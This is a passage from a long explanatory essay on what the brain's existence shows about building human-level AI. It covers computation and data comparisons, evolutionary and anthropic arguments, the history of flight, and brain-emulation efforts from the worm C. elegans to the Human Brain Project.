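On the central estimate, GPT-4 used 20 times as much computation as a person, while the Llama model was trained on 130,000 times as many words as a person encounters. Because the gap in data is much larger, the brain supports the claim that machines could learn from less text more strongly than the claim that they could manage with less computation.

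### When more computation still leaves a gap

GPT-4 fell well short of people on many cognitive tasks. Later models do far better, but they still don't build up skill on the job as an employee does. If a lifetime of brain activity amounts to only 10²⁴ operations, why do models that have used more still fall short of people on some tasks?

Carlsmith's central figure may be too low. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, a brain would perform 10²⁶ operations in 30 years, more than GPT-4's training took. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025, so some machines have passed that total too. A shortage of computation could therefore explain the remaining gaps only if the brain's work requires more operations per second than Carlsmith's main range includes. He allows for this but thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger.

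The 30-year total also leaves out evolution. A person starts life with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. A fair comparison might compare a model's whole training with evolution and childhood together. Astra learned new games quickly after an enormous amount of training, which may have given it some of what evolution gave us.

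Alternatively, machines may lack the right algorithm. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025) summarizes the former DeepMind researcher's view that the brain's secret lies in its reward functions, the rules by which it rates outcomes as good or bad, and not in its architecture. The interview also treats how the genome encodes these rules as inseparable from how people learn so much from so little.

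Evolution's contribution and a missing algorithm may largely be the same thing. What evolution passed on through DNA fits into 750 megabytes and consists of growth rules, learning rules and biases, the sort of thing engineers call an algorithm. The disagreement is then about how to get it. It might take a very long search, which more training could partly replace, or it might be an idea that a researcher could work out directly or learn by studying the brain. A machine has exceeded the brain's lifetime computation, but that is consistent with both possibilities.

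### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have used the brain's history to support a stronger claim than that human-level intelligence is possible. They argue that if a blind process could produce it, engineers probably can too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom set out one version of the argument roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
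2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The premise about engineers relies on optimism about their ability, and evolution provides no evidence for that optimism. Someone optimistic enough would not need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve the problem even if it had been extremely hard for evolution.

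In a second version, the engineers rerun evolution on a computer instead of relying on their own cleverness. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed from the number of neurons alive at one time. If there are 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, insects have 10²⁴ neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year, with 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take 10³⁷ operations per second. The most detailed neuron models would raise this to about 10⁴⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as their lower bound, though the least demanding neuron models they mention seem to reduce the figure only to 10³⁴.

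When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest computer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they calculated that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could save a lot of computation, because natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence and much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. They doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

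Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. We cannot infer this from our own existence. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how hard this was lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no observers.

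### What our existence tells us

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and discover you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers. You would certainly be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

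Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours theories with more observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more people like us. If this view starts out exactly as likely as the view that intelligence is hard to evolve, the assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. A guess about what might exist would then outweigh almost any evidence, which is a good reason not to base a forecast about engineering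 on the assumption.

Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone is not evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, but the evolution of intelligence in other lineages is. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use too. Intelligence also evolved separately in crows and elephants. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, so these other cases are evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to turn a simple nervous system into a fairly clever animal.

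These cases don't show that the other steps toward human intelligence were easy. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the first neurons may have been a rare accident. None of the other lineages reached human ability, and their brains may use methods that never could. Shulman and Bostrom compare such methods to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be extended to other tasks.

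The timing of human evolution also suggests that it involved few hard steps, meaning steps so improbable that each would usually take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If our ancestors had to pass n such steps in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where life completes them all would reach that point this early. With 100 steps, only about one in 5 billion would. There was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

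This limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced this kind of reasoning, took the late arrival of humans as a sign that intelligent life is rare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence is mixed and perhaps moderately supports the argument from evolution.

For many tasks, machines are now better evidence than our own evolution of how hard the task is for engineers. AlphaZero is such evidence for chess, because no selection effect guarantees that observers will find a computer that beats them at the game. The argument from evolution still matters for abilities that machines lack. If those abilities took extraordinary luck to evolve, people would be less likely to discover them on their own, and studying a brain that already has them would be more useful.

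### Forecasts from biological quantities

In 1988, Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10¹³ operations per second to match a brain, and expected supercomputers to reach human-level intelligence by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but none could think like a person in 2010. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, made a more detailed forecast in 2020. She considered several possible amounts of computation for training, including 10²⁴ operations, based on a human lifetime, and 10⁴¹, based on evolution, and combined them with trends in prices, spending and algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, was about 2050.

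Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, criticized this kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that we can't infer how much a machine needs from how much a brain needs. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the computation required depends mainly on what researchers know. A machine might need much less than a brain if their methods were good enough, but even as much computation as evolution used might not be enough if their methods were poor.

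His criticism works against anyone who uses the brain's computation to predict when AI will match human performance. It does not refute the claim that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough with the right software, because that claim is about what is possible. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had already defended Cotra's figures as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. But even a bound requires an assumption about when people will find the software, which no measurement of the brain can provide.

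### Two uses of the same proof

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who studied the neuroscience of memory before he co-founded DeepMind, calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and thinks we won't know whether a system is fully general until it matches everything the brain's architecture can do. As one test, he suggests training a machine only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

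That standard is stricter than the existence proof supports. Einstein could not have written Ramanujan's mathematics or built the first telescope, and he relied on geometry that other people had worked out. Hassabis's examples are the achievements of many brains of the same general design over centuries, with different upbringings and shared knowledge. No single brain has done all of it, so a machine could match any one person at every task and still fail his test.

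Hassabis also treats the brain's existence as a reason to study it. Like DiCarlo, he and his co-authors argued in their 2017 paper that probably only a few of the possible designs work, so it is useful to examine the one example we have. The brain's existence alone does not show that working designs are rare. Hassabis does not claim that engineers must study the brain. He told Manyika that it is an open empirical question whether scaling up today's models will be enough, and that he would not be surprised if AGI required a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer.

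Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025 by Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, cites the brain as evidence that AI could learn from much less data. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), which summarises an interview with Smith and Asher Spector, reports their view that today's models take in roughly half the internet to reach human-level reasoning, and that this is unnecessary. They see it as a sign of a fundamental gap in how people design AI. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, by one of the company's investors, gives the founders' reasoning that because people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of that data, there may be entirely new ways of learning to discover.

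The founders take inspiration from biology, but their argument rests only on the fact that people learn from so little data, and doesn't require them to copy a brain mechanism or even know one. The company's name fits this approach, since a flapping aeroplane would still be an aeroplane, with something borrowed from birds.

Their inference is reasonable as far as it goes, but children may need so few words partly because they have a better learning algorithm, which a company could hope to discover, and partly because evolution built in useful biases over hundreds of millions of years. If those biases explain most of the difference, a model that trains once on the whole internet and then picks up new tasks quickly may already be the closest practical equivalent to a child's learning. Researchers can test this by training models on about as many words as a child encounters, and some have held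 contests to do so.

Smith also discusses what would follow from a million-fold improvement in data efficiency. The Llama model would be left with about 12 million words, which is what a child hears in a little over two and a half years. Children of that age can talk, but they can't do the reasoning the company wants from its models. The brain's existence therefore supports an improvement of perhaps 100,000-fold, but not a million-fold. A machine might still achieve the million-fold improvement, because human efficiency doesn't limit what other designs can do.

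Smith also doesn't promise that efficient models would need little computation to run. According to TBPN Digest, he suspects they might be larger than today's, because the brain uses more computation per token than current models do. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, supports this. Speech runs at about 2.5 words per second, so the brain would use about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per word. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and uses about two operations per weight for each token, or roughly 10¹² per word. The brain's figure is about 400 times higher, though a listener's brain is also doing many other things, such as seeing and maintaining balance.

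## Copying, borrowing and understanding in flight and brain simulation

The brain's existence shows that a working design is possible, but it doesn't show how engineers should use the example. They can copy a natural design whole, borrow one mechanism from it, or learn the principle behind it and use that in a different design.

A locksmith can copy a key by tracing its outline onto a blank piece of metal, without knowing anything about the inside of the lock. In the 1940s, the Swiss engineer George de Mestral borrowed a mechanism from the burrs that stuck to his dog. He saw tiny hooks on them under a microscope and used hooks in the fastener he called Velcro. He had to know what the hooks did, but not how the plant grew them. A locksmith who understands that a key's notches lift a row of pins to the right heights can make a key even when the original is lost.

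Only learning the principle requires understanding the original. Borrowing requires knowing what one part does, and copying requires only accurate measurements if the copy is complete. In practice, copies are never complete. The new key may be brass where the old one was steel, and its handle may be a different shape. Each change assumes that the detail doesn't matter, and the locksmith can test that in seconds by trying the door. Copying a brain involves far more of these assumptions, and they are much harder to test.

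### What aircraft builders took from birds

In 1799, the English landowner George Cayley engraved a design for an aircraft on a silver disc. A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward, but Cayley's design used a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for propulsion, with a tail for steering. He knew that flapping was not essential to lift because birds can glide. He also recognised that a slightly curved wing lifts better than a flat one.

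The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied storks and published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. He measured the force of air on flat and curved surfaces, and found that a surface curved like a bird's wing produced much more lift than a flat one at small angles to the wind. Between 1891 and 1896 he made about 2,000 glides on curved wings. He still planned to propel later machines by flapping, with an engine that beat the wingtips. He steered by swinging his body, and died in 1896 after his glider stalled and fell.

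Clément Ader, a French engineer, came closer to copying an animal. His steam-powered *Éole* had a propeller, but its folding wings imitated a bat's. In October 1890 it rose about 20 centimetres and travelled about 50 metres. The French army paid for a larger bat-winged machine, *Avion III*, which failed its trials in 1897. Ader later claimed it had flown 300 metres, but the official report does not support him. He had copied the form of a bat's wing in detail, but the pilot had no good way to control the machine. A bat keeps its balance by constantly changing the shape of its wings, and Ader's copy reproduced little of that movement.

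Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, worked on control from the start. They used cords to twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other and the machine rolled. They tested this on a kite in 1899. In May 1900, Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wingtips. This letter is usually cited as evidence that the brothers borrowed the idea from birds, although it came after the kite test. In 1941, Orville wrote that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He said they had worked out principles and then looked to see whether birds used them. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, which is much easier for someone who already knows what to look for.

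The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. They had used the formula L = kSV²C, where L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing's area in square feet and V is the speed in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. Most experimenters took k to be 0.005, a figure associated with the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. For a 300-square-foot wing at 20 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the formula then gives 300 pounds of lift. The Wrights worked out that k was nearer 0.0033, which lowers the result to 198 pounds.

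They then built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan, and measured the lift of up to 200 small model wings. Long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones. Their 1902 glider's wingspan was more than six times the front-to-back depth of its wings, up from about three times in 1901. In December 1903, they flew with an engine and two propellers. They had designed the propellers, which no bird has, as rotating wings.

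The Wrights' aeroplane therefore had wings that curved and twisted like a bird's, but no feathers or flapping. Its success depended on knowing how lift varies with shape, angle and speed, and most of that knowledge came from testing wings rather than watching birds. It still fell short of a full theory. Mathematicians worked out between 1902 and 1906 why a curved wing lifts, but the Wrights did not use their results. Evidently, someone can learn a principle from a reliable table of measurements well enough to build on it.

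### How AI researchers use the comparison

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, that people achieved artificial flight when they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building a machine that can fool pigeons. They want researchers to study the principles of intelligence instead of trying to pass Turing's imitation game. Their advice is reasonable, but their history is only roughly right, because imitating birds gave inventors a good starting point. The Wrights tested curved wings in their wind tunnel, and they knew about curved wings largely from Lilienthal, who had studied storks.

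LeCun has used Ader's bat-winged machine in lectures as a warning against copying nature too closely. He argues that engineers learned from aerodynamics that feathers and flapping were unnecessary, and asks what the equivalent of aerodynamics is for intelligence. Nobody has given a generally accepted answer, and engineers built powerful language models without one. The closest thing they had was the finding that prediction error falls smoothly with scale. This finding is more like the Wrights' tables than a theory of lift, because builders can use it to predict results but not to explain them.

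In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines flight researchers from the 1890s who travel forward in time and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. When they get home, they set to work on reclining seats and double-paned windows. Brooks was criticising AI researchers who reproduced the most noticeable parts of human thought, such as reasoning with symbols, and neglected the perception and movement that he thought it depended on. His story shows how a working example can mislead people who don't know which parts make it work. Brain researchers face the same risk, like the few travellers in the story who glimpse an engine with its cover off and become preoccupied with it.

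In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, used flight to attack a common argument that human-level AI is far away. The argument is that brains have some property that machines lack, such as learning from little data, and that evolution took a very long time to produce it. In Kokotajlo's imaginary debate about flying machines, a sceptic points out that birds regrow feathers, sense tiny eddies in the air and soar for long distances without flapping. People still managed to build aeroplanes, despite these differences. Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would do. If a plain network ten times the size of a brain could match it, the brain would look just as intricate as it does now, so its intricacy is almost no evidence that matching it is hard. A sceptic has to show that the missing property is necessary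 and that engineers will not soon find a way to provide it.

This is a good reply to the sceptic, but Kokotajlo also makes a more doubtful claim about timing. He plotted engines' power relative to their weight and found that aeroplanes arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. He concludes that insight determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. Yet Ader's steam engine, which he had 13 years before the Wrights had their petrol engine, was reportedly at least as light for its power. Inventors needed a method of control as well as power, and finding one took them about another decade. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like someone to study other machines that had a natural model. Nuclear fusion, which has the sun as its model, is a less encouraging case than flight.

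The analogy between flight and thinking also has limits. A wing that produces lift in a wind tunnel will usually produce it on an aircraft, so the Wrights could improve one part at a time, but a part of a thinking machine may do nothing useful until the other parts exist. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so inventors could look for what these animals had in common, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. Aeroplanes carry far more than birds and fly much faster, but they can't land on a twig or heal a broken wing. The history of flight shows that engineers can match an animal at a particular task without understanding the animal, but not that they can match everything it does.

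### A worm with 300 neurons

Brain emulation is the most literal attempt to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write just like that person, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

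The obvious animal to start with is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons by the usual count. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. To make it, they sliced several worms into thin sections, photographed the sections with an electron microscope and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens, which took about 15 years. The diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects another, and about 600 gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly between cells.

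Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a model that can crawl, but signals pass from its nervous system to its body and not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends information from the body and its surroundings to the neurons. It models 136 neurons in detail and zigzags towards a chemical source as a real worm does. Its builders adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from worms, rather than measuring them.

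The wiring diagram leaves out much of what affects a worm's behavior. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons with light and measured the effect on others, in 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes expected from the diagram, partly because neurons also release substances that act on cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides, a large family of these substances.

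The diagram also contains details that may not matter. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Since both worms crawl, feed and find food, many individual connections can't be essential, but comparing the two diagrams doesn't show which connections are.

Researchers can also try to predict a worm's neural activity without using its anatomy. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Their networks are simulations by the definition above, because they need not produce the activity the way a worm does.

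### The fruit fly in a virtual body

Researchers have made faster progress with the fruit fly than with the worm, although the fly's brain is far larger. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's complete connectome to build a working model with more than 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron adds up incoming signals while the total steadily leaks away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold.

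For example, suppose the threshold is 10 and a quarter of the total leaks away at each step. With an input of 3 per step, the total goes 3, 5.3, 6.9, 8.2, 9.2, 9.9, 10.4, so the neuron fires at the seventh step. With an input of 2, the total levels off at 8 and the neuron never fires.

The connectome supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and an earlier study had predicted which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Shiu and colleagues had to set only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same everywhere. They chose it so that activating the neurons that taste sugar would produce a realistic response in the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. Of the model's 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

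This is impressive given how much the copy leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it has no gap junctions and almost none of the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state. But the tests covered only two circuits, both of which biologists already knew well, and wiring may matter more for direct pathways from taste to mouth movement than for hunger, sleep or memory.

Lappalainen and colleagues filled in missing details another way, using their knowledge of what the circuit is for, which is Marr's top level of description. They took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained the connection strengths that microscopy had not revealed until the network could detect motion in films. The model neurons then responded to particular directions of movement, as biologists had found in real flies.

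In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's co-founder calling the result the world's first embodied whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the published code came from Shiu's 2024 model and that Eon had not released the new code, which connects the brain to the body. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

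Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes the connection. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as contact with food into electrical input to particular sensory neurons and lets the activity spread through the brain model. It then reads a handful of output neurons, of which two control turning, one sets the forward speed and one extends the mouthpart.

So the brain model can determine that the fly should turn left, but it can't move six legs in the right order. In a real fly, the nerve cord does much of the leg coordination, but the connectome Eon used covers only the brain, so other software has to coordinate the legs. Eon's fly acts on signals that pass through wiring copied from a real animal, but it falls well short of the definition of emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues propose. Shiu, a senior scientist at Eon, is a co-author of their report.

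A newer map, which includes the nerve cord, covers about 166,700 neurons from the central nervous system of an adult male fly (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Its release in 2026 led to many online videos in which fly brains seemed to play Doom, trade Bitcoin and slice blocks in time to music in the game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concludes that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and stresses that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber video said that the system was overtrained on one song and could not play others. The system also made little use of what the fly was supposed to be seeing.

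Developers can always attach a trainable program to a brain model and teach that program the game. To find out whether the fly's wiring contributes anything, they could replace it with random connections, train the program again and compare the scores.

### From a mouse to a person

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | All of it, in several animals | 136 detailed neurons; zigzag crawling |
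| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Nearly the whole brain; feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | 52,000 detailed neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or a millionth of the brain | All neurons, with wiring mostly guessed |

The human model in the table shows that computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed. Its wiring came from a brain scan far too coarse to show single neurons, and its neurons averaged 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

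For the mouse, the first obstacle is the cost of the map. According to an Asimov Press essay, the medical charity Wellcome estimated in 2023 that the images would cost $200–300 million, that having people correct software's mistakes in tracing neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, and that the whole job could take up to 17 years. The essay's own estimate is $100 million and about five years. That estimate relies on three recent advances: a gel that swells brain tissue to 20 times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, proteins that label each neuron with its own colour, and software that does much of the correcting.

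Wellcome's estimate comes to about $100 to $300 for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, and the newer one to less than $1.50. Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost for young zebrafish at about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the original worm. For the newer estimate to be right, the cost must fall another 70-fold, using methods that nobody has yet combined on a whole mouse brain. Costs have fallen by more than that before, but over decades. Even if the estimate is right, the map alone would take five years, longer than the two years Eon has allowed for an emulation.

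A complete map would still not show the neurons' activity. Microscopes can follow about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, all near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mouse to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They recommend studying worms, fish and flies until researchers can predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then applying those rules to mammals. So copying a large brain will require some understanding, because measurement alone can't provide everything the copy needs.

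### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram tried to simulate a brain long before such maps existed. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* quotes his prediction in a 2009 talk that "we can do it within 10 years", after which he would send a hologram to speak to the audience. In 2013, the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes. He said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

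Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014, Markram and two other leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in 2015 the board replaced the three leaders with a larger group. The project had expected €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

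The project's roughly 500 scientists did produce detailed maps of some 200 brain regions and personalised brain models to help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. They were testing the models in a trial with 356 patients. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project*, an interview with the scientific director Katrin Amunts, also lists about 3,000 papers and 160 free software tools. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says outside experts found that the project had significantly advanced neuroscience, though EBRAINS is the project's successor. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, was less satisfied. He told the journalist Miryam Naddaf, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

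Markram's earlier Blue Brain Project, which modeled rat cortex, shows why it is difficult to simulate a brain without a map. Its researchers placed model neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals matched measurements. Their latest model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its activity resembles that of real tissue in several ways. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different settings can produce similar activity. A match is therefore weak evidence that the model works the way a rat's brain does.

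The project's failure to simulate a brain shows that a large budget and a supercomputer can't make up for not knowing what to simulate. It doesn't mean that brain research is useless for building AI, because the project spent its money mainly on neuroscience, medicine and computing tools.

### Could neuroscientists understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording investigated whether neuroscientists' methods would explain how a brain works if they could measure everything in it. They tried the methods on a machine whose workings engineers know completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip powered early home computers and, in a slightly different version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and rebuilt its roughly 3,500 transistors in software, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor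 at every moment while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Method | What they did to the chip | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | Disabled one transistor at a time | Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the games |
| Tuning curves | Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen | Some transistors responded most to a particular brightness |
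| Regional averages | Averaged the activity within patches of the chip | Rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings |
| Pattern finding | Looked for a few patterns that explained most of the activity | The clock signal and some signals for using memory, along with patterns of no obvious meaning |

No transistor in the chip is devoted to a game. Each belongs to a small circuit for something like adding two digits. One game may use that circuit at a moment when the others do not, so a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. The chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, carrying it out and moving on to the next, and none of the methods revealed this cycle.

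Jonas and Kording acknowledge that chips differ from brains. The chip does one thing at a time, and losing a single transistor can stop it completely, while brains lose neurons all the time and keep working. The three video games were also a poor choice of behaviours, and a good experimenter would have fed the chip simpler inputs and tested specific ideas about it. These are reasons to expect neuroscientists to do better on brains than Jonas and Kording did on the chip. But they had perfect recordings of every part of the chip, which no neuroscientist has of a brain, and more data of the same kind would not have helped them.

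The experiment is also a successful case of copying. The software version of the chip played the games correctly, though the people who made it from photographs did not need to know anything about Donkey Kong or the chip's instruction cycle. They needed to know how the transistors were connected, what rule each one follows, and that details such as the colour of the chip's casing don't affect that rule. Copying a brain requires roughly this much understanding. Engineers wrote the rule for transistors, but nobody knows how much the rule for neurons must include, and it may differ between cell types.

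### Why building might be easier than understanding

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI researcher, thinks that engineers can avoid most of this difficulty. His argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution uses whatever works, so brains probably do some things in ways that are too messy for anyone to explain.
2. If a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that is useful.
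3. They can then write ordinary code that does the same thing in a simpler way.
4. So people can build a machine that uses the brain's main learning methods long before they can explain the brain in full.

Byrnes illustrates the mess with a 1996 experiment by Adrian Thompson, who had a computer evolve a circuit on a reprogrammable chip by keeping the versions that worked best. The final circuit used only 37 logic gates, far fewer than the job seemed to need, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. It relied on physical quirks that engineers normally try to suppress and that a wiring diagram would have omitted.

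Byrnes's main biological example is a group of about 30 neurons that controls the movements of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how the neurons produce their rhythm. But their output is only a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could write a one-line program to produce one.

He applies his argument mainly to the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict things. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might have evolved because it helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499, and might have no simple explanation. For the same reason, he expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a microscopic worm. Researchers can name and aim for human abilities such as holding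 a conversation or inventing a tool, while any feature of the worm's neurons might be an accident or an adaptation to a rare event.

The weak point of the argument is the claim that people can find out what a useful circuit does. The stomach rhythm is a favourable example because its effect is visible, unlike what most circuits in the cortex contribute to a thought. Even if a simple description of a circuit exists, it may take a very long time to find. Byrnes's own example of the Riemann hypothesis suggests this, since mathematicians have failed for more than 150 years to explain a pattern in a function they can define exactly. The stomach rhythm also has to adjust to feeding and keep going as the water warms and cools. One line of code would leave out these adjustments, which is fine if the builder only wants a regular beat.

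Byrnes also admits that he is relying on a gut feeling when he says researchers already vaguely understand the cortex, and that many neuroscientists disagree. Language models can now carry on conversations, one of the abilities he lists, and their builders did not first work out how the cortex does it. He may be right that building brain-inspired AI is easier than explaining the brain, but these models suggest that there are even easier ways to produce at least some of the abilities he has in mind.

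An engineer building a learning system can test whether a mechanism matters by leaving it out, retraining the system and seeing whether its score falls. Testing an emulation of a particular brain is harder. People who emulate a mouse must check whether the copy still acts like a mouse in situations they did not anticipate, and when it goes wrong, any of billions of connections could be responsible.

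## What AI took from brain and animal research

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have taken ideas from studies of brains and animals, used them for years, and dropped the parts that didn't help. In doing so, they have found out which parts of the biology matter, mostly without planning to. From this history we can tell whether each idea really came from the brain, which of Marr's levels it belonged to, and how much of the biological detail survived.

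### The artificial neuron

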